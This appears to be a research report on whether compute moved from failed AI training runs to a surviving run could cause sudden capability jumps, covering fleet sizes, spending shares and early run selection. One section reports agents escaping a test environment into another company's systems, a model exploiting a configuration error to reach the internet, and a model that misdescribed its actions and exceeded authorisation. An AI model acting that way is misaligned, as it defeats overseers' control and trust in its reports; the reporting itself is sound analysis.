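The steamship *Great Eastern* is probably the closest historical parallel to a training run suddenly given many times the usual compute. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea. By AI Impacts' usual method, its size was about 400 years ahead of its time, but its usefulness was not nearly so far ahead. Its owners never filled the holds and lost money on it for years, and when it hit a rock, it was too big for the standard repair methods. It later laid the second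 transatlantic telegraph cable. A model with eight times the planned compute could similarly be disappointing in use despite its record size, although developers have much better evidence that larger models work than Brunel had for larger ships.

Under another of AI Impacts' rules, less of a developer's gain from failed runs would count as a jump. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a technology that makes no progress for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once has not had a discontinuity. A developer whose runs have mostly failed may also have gone a long time without a better model, and part of its gain would then be catching up. Suppose its previous best model used one unit of compute and came out a year before the new one, which uses 8.2. If training compute normally grows fourfold a year, the new model would have been expected to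 use four units. It uses about twice that, so the jump is worth about three and a half months of progress instead of ten.

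## How much compute could a developer move to one run?

In the worked example, ten runs each had a tenth of the chips, so the survivor could get at most ten times as many. Every run has a limit of this kind. If a run uses a fraction $f$ of the developer's R&D compute on the day the others stop, its reallocation factor can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{f}$$

because at that point the run has all the R&D compute there is. A run that uses 5% of the compute could grow by a factor of 20, while one that uses half could only double. Developers rarely publish what fraction their large runs use. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI, and most of them are estimates of money rather than chips.

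### What developers spend on final runs

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports on documents OpenAI shared with investors that September. The reports listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models, mostly for customers), and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years. Amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so OpenAI probably bought more than $1 billion of research compute that year. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and doubled the figure, which brings total R&D compute, including training, to $5 billion. A four-year spread would bring it to $7 billion. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year.

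Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs. The most expensive by far was GPT-4.5, which probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Mid-range values, such as 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.10 an hour, give about $390 million. Adding the other released models brings the total to roughly $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion spent on R&D compute. If R&D compute cost $7 billion instead, the share was about 7%.

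That was one company in one year, but two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those figures with the estimated cost of the final runs behind the companies' models. Because a company pays for a model's compute some months before releasing the model, they matched each year's spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later.

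| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is probably too low, because the calculation still counts the experiments that led to those models. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only compute it rented, so its true share may be below 12.3%.

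Denain and Wu also warn that spending isn't proportional to FLOP. Chips used for experiments sit idle between jobs, or while someone finds a bug, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training, and the final runs' share of FLOP is higher than their share of spending. But spending is probably the better measure of how much compute a developer could move, because a chip that sits idle half the time costs as much as a busy one and can work at the large run's efficiency once it has moved there.

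### A year's spending and a day's chips

A run can only take over chips that are doing something else on the day it needs them, so these shares of a year's spending don't directly determine its ceiling. Putting them straight into the formula would give ceilings of about 10 for OpenAI (9.6%), 8 for Z.ai (12.3%) and 4.4 for MiniMax (22.6%).

Suppose a developer has a constant number of chips and one run uses a tenth of the year's compute in three months. In three months the whole fleet does a quarter of the year's work, so the run occupies

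$$f = \frac{0.1}{0.25} = 0.4$$

or 40% of the fleet while it lasts. Its ceiling is 2.5, not 10. The ceiling rises with the length of the run:

| Time taken to use a tenth of the year's compute | Share of the fleet in use | Highest possible reallocation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60% | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 40% | 2.5 |
| 4 months | 30% | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 20% | 5 |
| 12 months | 10% | 10 |

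Fleets grow, so the limit also depends on when in the year the run takes place. If the fleet quadruples smoothly between January and December, a three-month run that uses a tenth of the year's compute occupies about 72% of the chips if it begins in January, but only 26% if it begins in October. Giving the run every chip for those three months would multiply its compute by about 1.4 in the first case and 3.9 in the second.

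Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) allows a more direct check for GPT-4.5. It estimates that OpenAI's fleet had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. (An H100-equivalent is hardware with the same peak speed as one H100.) GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024. If the fleet grew smoothly, OpenAI had about 210,000 H100-equivalents in the middle of that period, and if it divided them the same way as its spending, about 155,000 were for R&D. A run on 63,000 chips would have used about 41% of those, which gives a ceiling of about 2.5. The ceiling would be 3.9 with 40,000 chips and 1.5 with 100,000.

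This calculation doesn't use Epoch AI's estimate of what the final runs cost, so its close match with the 40% above is somewhat reassuring, but both calculations rely on the same guess about GPT-4.5's cluster. In the worked example, with a ceiling of 2.5, a run that takes over all the compute on day 20 would end up with 2.2 times its planned compute instead of 8.2 times. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the run would gain about four months of progress instead of ten.

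A very large reallocation factor mostly means that the run started small. A pilot on 2% of the R&D compute could in principle grow fiftyfold, but it would end up with the same chips as any other run that took over the whole fleet. If the developer's previous best model had used 40% of an equally large fleet for the same length of time, the new model would have at most 2.5 times as much compute.

### Fleets in 2026

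Developers now have far more chips than when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into computing capacity using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and an assumed mix of older and newer ones. By its estimate the fleet grew about 17-fold in two years. Its median estimates for five developers at the end of 2025 were:

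| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

These totals include the chips that serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, so its R&D fleet at the end of the year was roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI notes that a million H100-equivalents would be enough for dozens of simultaneous runs on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. A developer could therefore have many substantial runs going at once, as the scenario requires, though that doesn't mean any developer does.

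OpenAI released its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company called the training run its largest ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas. If each GPU was worth two and a half H100s, which is about right for the Blackwell chips Nvidia has sold since 2024, the run used at least 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is 29% of OpenAI's R&D fleet at the end of 2025, so moving the whole fleet to the run would have multiplied its compute by about 3.5, which is the ceiling. If the fleet had doubled by the time of the run, the ceiling would be about 7. Both ceilings are probably too high, because "more than 100,000" could be well above 100,000.

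So the largest runs may have more room to grow than they did in 2024. Epoch AI similarly wrote in 2025 that data centres were still expanding while training runs were growing more slowly than before, which left more compute available relative to the size of a run.

Much of that room may be in the wrong place, however. OpenAI rents from several cloud companies, and if Astra's run already had most of the chips at the Texas site, adding more would have meant training across sites. Anthropic has a further problem because it uses three families of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts about 500,000 of Anthropic's H100-equivalents at one Amazon campus in Indiana, all of them Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Anthropic's other chips include Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Trainium chips elsewhere. Engineers would have to adapt the code before a run could switch to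 another family, and a run whose chips work in lockstep can't easily mix families. SpaceXAI has fewer chips, but most of them were in two data centres in Memphis at the end of 2025.

### What else the chips are doing

The ceiling of $1/f$ assumes that the surviving run takes every other R&D chip. In the scenario it takes only the chips of abandoned runs. If those runs held a fraction $q$ of the compute outside the surviving run, the reallocation factor is

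$$1 + q\,\frac{1 - f}{f}$$

which reaches $1/f$ only when $q$ is 1.

| Surviving run's share of R&D compute | Abandoned runs held 25% of the rest | 50% of the rest | All of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Nobody outside the companies seems to know $q$. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024 went to work other than the final runs, but that includes small experiments and data generation as well as abandoned runs. Only abandoning a large run would free many chips at once. A thousand small experiments might use as many chips in total, but they end at different times, and researchers usually have more experiments waiting to use the chips.

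A developer could also stop the small experiments, but it would then know less about how to train its next model. Stopping data generation might hurt the surviving run, particularly in reinforcement learning, where the developer has to keep making new tasks.

AI agents that help with research are a newer use of R&D compute. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices customers pay. A thousand researchers at that rate would use about $220 million a year. That is less than half a percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, so taking the agents away would free very little. (The heaviest users may use far more than the median, so the true total could be several times higher.)

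Some of the freed chips may also have to go to safety monitoring. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new system for monitoring models during training and testing uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so if a run gained 100,000 chips, monitoring could take as many as 17,000 of them.

A developer could also move the chips that serve customers. In 2025 these made up about half of OpenAI's fleet, so taking all of them would double every ceiling above but shut down a service with around a billion users. Taking a fifth of them would raise a ceiling from 2.5 to 3. In 2024, by Epoch AI's figures, $1.8 billion of inference compute supported about $3.7 billion of revenue, or roughly $10 million a day. OpenAI could slow down the free service first, so taking a fifth of the chips wouldn't immediately lose it a fifth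 of its revenue. But paying customers can switch to a competitor, and some might not come back.

Microsoft and Amazon also run OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's share of this might add about 25% to OpenAI's total compute, but OpenAI doesn't control those chips, so it can't move them to a training run. Google and Meta, by contrast, control the chips that serve their main businesses and could reassign some of them if they accepted the loss to those businesses. Outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 about half of Meta's AI chips were used to choose posts and advertisements rather than for frontier AI.

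A developer can also rent its freed chips to another company. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% from the start of that year to May. At $2 an hour, 100,000 H100s rent for almost $5 million a day, so a developer with failed runs has a real alternative to moving all the freed chips to a surviving run. The customer can get more chips from such a deal than from its own failed runs. Colossus 1 alone was equal to a quarter of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

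### When large runs disappointed or stopped

Several large training runs since 2024 have disappointed their developers or stopped early. If developers often moved chips from failed runs to surviving ones, with large effects on capability, these would be natural cases in which to look for it.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called Orion internally, is the best documented case. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), considers it likely that OpenAI had hoped to call it GPT-5. The run's chips became free because OpenAI finished the run and released the model, not because it abandoned the run. By then OpenAI had found a better use for compute. Around September 2024, researchers developed new methods of post-training (the stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) that taught models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a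 model trained with these methods needed about a tenth of the pretraining compute for the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If the chips had all gone to one promising run, GPT-5 should have used much more. Epoch AI's explanation is that scaling up post-training would have required more experiments than OpenAI had compute or time for, or training data it didn't have. Competition also discouraged delay. This suggests that much of the extra compute went to experiments, although Epoch AI infers this from spending and does not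 trace the GPT-4.5 cluster.

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a weaker case because less is known about it. According to Epoch AI, it used more than three times the training compute of GPT-4 but didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies. That is evidence that a large run can disappoint, but it doesn't show what Meta did with the chips afterwards. Even a clear record of how Meta reused them would be hard to interpret, because any later model also benefited from a lot of new compute. Late in 2025 Meta made frontier AI a much higher priority and signed large deals to rent compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

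OpenAI held back some runs in 2026 for a different reason. In July, AI agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

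OpenAI did not explain in either post how it used the chips in the meantime, but there are some hints. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was giving more compute to understanding how its systems reason and act, and Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) says that resources shifted towards safety. OpenAI also prioritised safety and alignment work when moving to its more secure computing environments. None of this shows that OpenAI moved the chips from its other work to a single capability run.

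OpenAI may not have had a run that could use the chips. The pause affected all reinforcement learning on its latest models because all of it raised the same security concerns, and many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to the new environments. In the scenario, by contrast, at least one good run has to survive the failures. The chips would also have been available only briefly. A 100-day run that had 2.5 times its usual chips for two weeks would finish with about 1.2 times its planned compute.

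OpenAI stopped work again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It halted the affected run, along with training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the original incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause ending on 1 October would have begun around 20 September, so "2" may be a typo for "20".) The one recorded use of compute during this pause was to run teams of AI agents that looked for ways out of OpenAI's research environments and found several. The Tribune's report doesn't give the number of chips this took or explain what happened to the rest.

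Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, attributes the decision to the model's failure to meet safety standards. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Astra was also better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks.

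OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but not the model itself. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company plans to find out what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model, which could shape later versions of GPT-6. An obvious way to do that would be more reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint, in which case the model would need training chips for longer than planned. The cancellation does free the chips that would have served the model to customers, but neither Rai nor Digital Trends reports what OpenAI did with them.

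### The jump in scores in late 2024

The best models did improve unusually fast during the months when OpenAI was finishing GPT-4.5. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, was 130.0 in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It rose to 135.9 in September with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and to 142.7 in December with the full version of o1.

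That is a gain of 12.7 points in less than six months. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, so the best score rose by roughly 17 points a year from June 2024. At that rate, 12.7 points would take about nine months, which puts o1 three months ahead of trend. Earlier progress was slower. If it was half as fast, the same gain would have taken almost a year and a half, which puts o1 about a year ahead.

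Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several trend lines to this period and tested how well each predicted later models left out of the fit. On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models worked best. The reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming problems with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration. The other three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically, which makes the problems easy to use in reinforcement learning.

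o1 was probably a sudden jump by the definition used here, but it is poor evidence for reallocation because OpenAI had changed its method. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, and gave them more compute when answering questions. Any of these changes could have raised the scores even if no compute moved from a failed run, and the extra compute for answering doesn't count as training compute.

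The timing and the amounts of compute also fit badly with reallocation. OpenAI released o1-preview in the same month that GPT-4.5 probably finished its run, so chips from that run would have come too late to train o1-preview. They could have helped train the full version of o1, but it may not have needed many chips. Epoch AI estimated that turning a base model into an early reasoning model took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the base model. If the base model took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and the reasoning training took 10% of that, the reasoning training would need $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A cluster of 40,000 H100s, the low estimate for GPT-4.5, could do that in about six days even at a tenth of its peak speed.

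## How early can a developer tell which runs deserve more compute?

A developer can't move chips away from its worst runs until it knows which ones they are. The ten-run example assumed that it knew by day 20. Researchers have worked on a smaller version of this problem for more than a decade, because anyone who trains a neural network has to choose its hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that training doesn't adjust. The obvious method is to train many versions with different settings and keep the best, which wastes most of the compute on bad versions.

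### Three older algorithms

Three algorithms from 2015 to 2017, before the first GPT model, reduce this waste. Successive halving is the simplest:

1. Divide the total budget equally among several rounds.
2. In each round, split that round's budget equally among the runs still going, and train them.
3. Test every run on data kept out of training.
4. Drop the worse half and start the next round, until one run is left.

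Each round of successive halving has the same budget but half as many runs, so every survivor gets twice as much training as in the round before. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, took the algorithm from earlier work on a related statistical problem and found that it typically matched the accuracy of standard methods about ten times faster. Their models were tiny by current standards. For one that predicted film ratings, training all 64 versions equally took two to eight times as long as successive halving to reach the same error.

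They also explained why no such method can be certain. A run's loss eventually settles, but an observer can't tell how quickly from the early part of the curve, so a run that is behind could always finish first. An observer can safely rank two runs only when each run's distance from its final loss is less than half the gap between the two final losses. If all runs settle at similar speeds, the hardest pairs to rank are therefore those with similar final losses, where a mistake matters least.

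In successive halving, the developer must choose how many runs to start. With a fixed budget, they can start many and judge them after very little training, or start a few and judge them later. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) tries several starting numbers in turn. In one example, a run can have at most 81 passes through the data. The most aggressive version starts 81 runs and keeps the best third after one, three, nine and 27 passes, which leaves one run. The most cautious version trains five runs for all 81 passes. Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular methods that use earlier results to choose which settings to try next.

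How aggressively it was best to stop weak runs varied by problem. The second most aggressive version did best in that example, while the most aggressive one did best on two of three harder image problems. Hyperband handles this by running all five versions, which takes about five times as much compute as running one. A developer whose runs fill its fleet for 100 days doesn't have that much compute, so it has to guess how aggressively to stop runs.

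*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method that keeps the number of runs constant and periodically compares their scores. In one version, a run in the bottom fifth copies the weights and settings of a random run in the top fifth, multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues from there. With 40 runs learning to play 3D games, this raised the best agent's average score from 93% of human performance to 106%. A developer is more likely to have ten very large runs than 40, and the results were less reliable with ten runs or fewer, because all the runs in a small group can end up copying the same mediocre one.

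Population-based training doesn't speed up any single run. It uses a bad run's chips to train a modified copy of a good run, so the good run's reallocation factor stays at one. Hyperband caps each run at an amount of training chosen in advance and uses the compute this saves to try more settings. Successive halving is closest to the scenario in this report, since surviving runs get the budget of the runs that stop. But that budget is measured in training steps, and a survivor could complete the extra steps by training for longer. A sudden jump requires the survivor to train faster by using the extra chips.

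### Sixteen runs and four cuts

Suppose a developer applies successive halving to large runs. Sixteen equal runs share a fixed fleet on a 100-day schedule, and the developer drops half of those remaining on days 20, 40, 60 and 80. With perfect scaling, the run that survives every cut progresses like this:

| Days | Runs sharing the fleet | Survivor's compute per day, relative to the start | Survivor's total by the end, relative to its full plan |
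|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 16 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 21–40 | 8 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 41–60 | 4 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 61–80 | 2 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 81–100 | 1 | 16 | 6.2 |

The last run ends up with 16 times its original compute per day, but it gets there in four doublings and finishes with 6.2 times its planned compute. If the developer had instead dropped fifteen runs on day 20, the survivor would have gone straight to 16 times its original rate and finished with 13 times its planned compute.

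Progress is still fast in the staged version, where the survivor's total compute roughly doubles in the last 20 days. That would take six months if training compute normally grew fourfold a year. But if a developer halves its runs this way every time, its trend already includes the 6.2-fold gain. For that developer, a round in which fifteen runs fail on day 20 gives the survivor only 2.1 times the usual compute. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that equals about three and a half months of growth.

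A large single step therefore requires many runs to fail at nearly the same time. If each of the sixteen runs independently has a 50% chance of passing the first review, the chance that exactly one passes is 1 in 4,096. If each has a 10% chance, exactly one passes 33% of the time, but none passes 19% of the time.

How many runs survive a cut depends on whether the developer compares them with one another or with a fixed standard. If the developer repeatedly drops the worse half, one run always survives, even if all sixteen are bad. A fixed standard can remove fifteen runs at once, or all sixteen.

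### Runs that fail together

Runs that share code and data are more likely to fail together, but a fault in something every run uses leaves no good run to receive the chips. For just one run to survive, the fault has to affect all the others. This could happen if fifteen runs used a faulty new dataset and the sixteenth still used the old one.

In that case, the survivor isn't likely to be exceptional. It survived because it didn't use the faulty dataset, which is weak evidence that its method is good. The earlier argument that a sole survivor probably has an unusually good method is much stronger when the runs fail for separate reasons.

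A developer can often repair a shared fault, and then the other fifteen runs need their chips back. But even a short reallocation could matter. If the survivor had the whole fleet for ten days and its normal share for the other 90, it would finish with 2.5 times its planned compute, assuming it could use all the chips efficiently.

Moving the chips can also expose a fault in the training code. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained at Cerebras, a maker of AI chips. Some low-level code for calculating the loss had a numerical error that appeared only when the chips processed certain numbers of examples at a time. The problem began when the job restarted with a different allocation of compute. Even after smoothing, the loss curve didn't visibly rise until 90% of the way through training, but by comparing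 it with a smaller model's curve, the researchers found that the run had started to go wrong at around 60%.

A surviving run that suddenly gets sixteen times as many chips would probably have to divide its work differently, so it could run into the same kind of bug. Jamieson and Talwalkar left the downsides of switching resources between runs to future work. For a large run, those include the risk of breaking something that worked before.

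### Judging a language model by its early loss

The simplest rule is to continue whichever run is ahead. According to Bergsma and colleagues, the Falcon team chose the final learning rate for its language models this way, by continuing the run that was doing best after the brief warm-up at the start of training.

Keeping the current leader can go wrong because loss curves sometimes cross. How much a run gains late in training from lowering the learning rate depends on its other settings, so a run that is behind halfway through can finish ahead. Bergsma and colleagues tested different strengths of weight decay, which continually shrinks a model's weights a little. Keeping the current leader worked at first for a 3.3-billion-parameter model but failed for a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

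They instead predict the final loss from the shape of a smaller model's loss curve. They divided each loss curve by its final value and found that curves from models of different sizes nearly coincided when the models had the same number of tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same share of training over which the optimizer in effect averages its updates. A developer can therefore train a small model under matching conditions, train the large candidates part of the way, and estimate each candidate's final loss by finding the value that best fits its partial curve to the small model's shape. This method identified a setting very close to the best after 30% of training for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10% for the larger one.

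Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on 682 real training runs in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They gave language models and other forecasting programs the first fifth of each run and scored their predictions for the rest on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming that nothing changes and 1 is perfect. On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning (further training on more specific data), the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62. In a smaller test, the strongest language models scored 0.51 to 0.54 with the first tenth of a run and 0.61 to 0.62 with the first fifth, so most of the useful information came in the first tenth.

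They also replayed ten sets of pretraining runs, 85 runs in all, to see what would have happened if a developer had stopped most of them a fifth of the way through. Continuing only the run with the best forecast gave a final loss that was, on average, within 1% of the best, as a share of the range of final losses in each set. A developer who instead kept the runs that were leading at that point would have had to continue a quarter of them in one group of sets and half in the other to do as well. Compared with that approach, using the forecasts saved 34% of the compute in the first group and 43% in the second.

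So cutting to one run on day 20 of 100 seems feasible for pretraining, at least when the candidates are fairly similar. The runs in each set came from one project and differed in settings such as learning rate, model size or data. Rival methods would be harder to rank, partly because a model's training loss also depends on how predictable its data are. The runs studied were also public and far smaller than the largest ones at leading companies.

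Reinforcement learning runs were much harder to forecast. On their noisy reward curves, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison scored 0.13. When Zhao and colleagues replayed sets of these runs, choosing by forecast worked no better than keeping whichever run was currently ahead. A developer that spends much of its compute on reinforcement learning would therefore have less reason to trust an early choice.

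The developer would also have little warning that the chosen run was about to break down. The researchers mixed 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 healthy ones. When they allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, only one monitor caught at least half of the failures, and it used the same measurement they had used to label many of the runs as failures. A surviving run could therefore look excellent on day 20, receive the other runs' chips, and fail on day 40. The developer would still have the other runs' checkpoints, but those would be 20 days old.

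Knowing how a run differs from others can help more than watching its training curve. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the first fifth of training. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point identified the better run in 46% of 36 pairs. Two language models that read a description of the change got all 36 right. But the change was simple, and a company's researchers may not understand a new method as well.

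### From small runs to large ones

Developers do most of their ranking of candidate runs before starting a large one. *DataDecide* (2025) tested how well small models predict which pretraining data will work best for a billion-parameter model on ten tasks. Ranking the datasets with models of a single small size was at least as accurate, for the same compute, as any of eight methods that fitted scaling laws, which are formulas for how performance changes with model size and data.

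If small tests were completely reliable, a developer would start only the best large run, and hardly any large runs would fail. Developers have a reason to start several large runs and abandon most of them when small tests are misleading or inconclusive. Reallocation therefore becomes less important as small tests improve. It becomes more useful when developers can better forecast how a large run will turn out from its first part.

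People disagree about how far small-scale results can be trusted to carry over to larger runs. One forum writer, who says he has no inside knowledge, guesses that companies usually prove a new training method using at least 1% of the final run's compute. Like ByteDance's engineers, he says that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in a large run, where researchers combine them with everything else. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that his colleagues tried ideas at several sizes and looked at the trend. He said they never knew whether it would continue, so they had to keep training big models to find out.

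Another writer points out that three of the largest advances started in tiny experiments: the transformer (the design behind nearly all language models), mixture of experts, and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to run. The original papers used about $10^{19}$ FLOP, which is less than a single H100 can do in a day and about seven orders of magnitude below the largest training runs when he wrote. He concedes that big advances are probably the easiest to notice in small tests, so smaller improvements may be harder to spot this way.

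Both writers could be right, because finding a method takes less compute than proving that it works at scale. A company might discover something with $10^{19}$ FLOP and still want a test at $10^{24}$ before using $10^{26}$. Other forum participants cite studies in which newer algorithms beat older ones at both old and new scales, which suggests that most gains carry over. One exception is reinforcement learning on hard problems. A very weak model almost never solves them, so there are almost no correct answers to reward, and a developer that tested the method only on such a model would wrongly drop it.

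If two orders of magnitude is about right, ordinary proving runs are too small to matter here. Fifteen abandoned tests that each used 1% of a final run's compute would free only 15% of what one final run needs. Reallocation can have a large effect only if the developer abandons runs much bigger than those needed to prove a method. But a surviving run whose compute grows sixteenfold is only 1.2 orders of magnitude above the scale at which it proved itself. By the first writer's standard, its advantage has a good chance of lasting across that gap.

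### Choosing too early or too late

Waiting gives the developer better evidence, but it leaves less of the run to accelerate. For the sixteen runs, if the developer makes a single cut and keeps one survivor, the cost of waiting looks like this (the last column assumes perfect scaling and twelvefold annual growth in effective compute):

| Day of the cut | Survivor's total, relative to its plan | Equivalent progress |
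|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 12.9 months |
| 20 | 13.0 | 12.4 months |
| 30 | 11.5 | 11.8 months |
| 50 | 8.5 | 10.3 months |
| 80 | 4.0 | 6.7 months |

Waiting loses little progress at first and more later. Going from day 10 to day 20 loses about half a month of progress, while going from day 50 to day 80 loses more than three and a half months.

The value of waiting depends on how much better the best method is than the others. Suppose one method's advantage over fifteen equally good alternatives is equivalent to doubling compute, or about 3.3 months here. Waiting from day 10 to day 20 is worthwhile if it raises the chance of picking the best method by more than about 16 percentage points. Waiting from day 20 to day 50 would have to raise it by 61 points, which is impossible if the chance at day 20 is already above 39%. With the accuracy researchers have found for pretraining, a developer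 should usually choose well before the halfway point. Early results are less informative in reinforcement learning, but waiting may not help much there either if later results are just as noisy.

The developer could compromise by keeping two runs on day 20 and choosing between them on day 50. The surviving run then finishes with 10.6 times its planned compute instead of 13, a loss of about one month. In exchange, the developer gets another 30 days of evidence and a spare run if one of the two breaks down. The surviving run's compute also rises in two steps, eightfold and then twofold, instead of sixteenfold at once.

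## What one run gains from more compute

With the added chips, the surviving run can finish its planned training sooner or train further by its original end date. Real runs fall short of the perfect scaling that the worked examples have assumed so far. The shortfall depends largely on how much data the run was already processing in each step.

### Why ten times the chips rarely gives ten times the speed

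The simplest way to add chips to a run is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, and then the groups combine their corrections to the parameters. With ten times as many groups, the run can process ten times as much data per step in about the same time. But training still takes a certain number of steps, which must run in order because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

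McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how data and steps trade off. A batch gives only a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters, and the variance of that noise falls in proportion to the batch size $B$. They approximated the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic curve and found the step size with the largest expected improvement. That improvement is

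$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

where $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the improvement from a noiseless estimate and $B_{\text{noise}}$ measures how noisy single examples are. For batches much smaller than $B_{\text{noise}}$, doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per step. For much larger ones, doubling it achieves almost nothing.

Since each step makes only part of the best possible progress, the run needs correspondingly more steps. Averaged over a whole run, the number of steps $S$ and the number of examples $E$ needed to reach a given loss are

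$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

where $S_{\min}$ is the fewest steps that could ever be enough, $E_{\min}$ is the fewest examples, and $B_{\text{crit}} = E_{\min}/S_{\min}$ is the critical batch size. Eliminating $B$ gives the usual form of the result:

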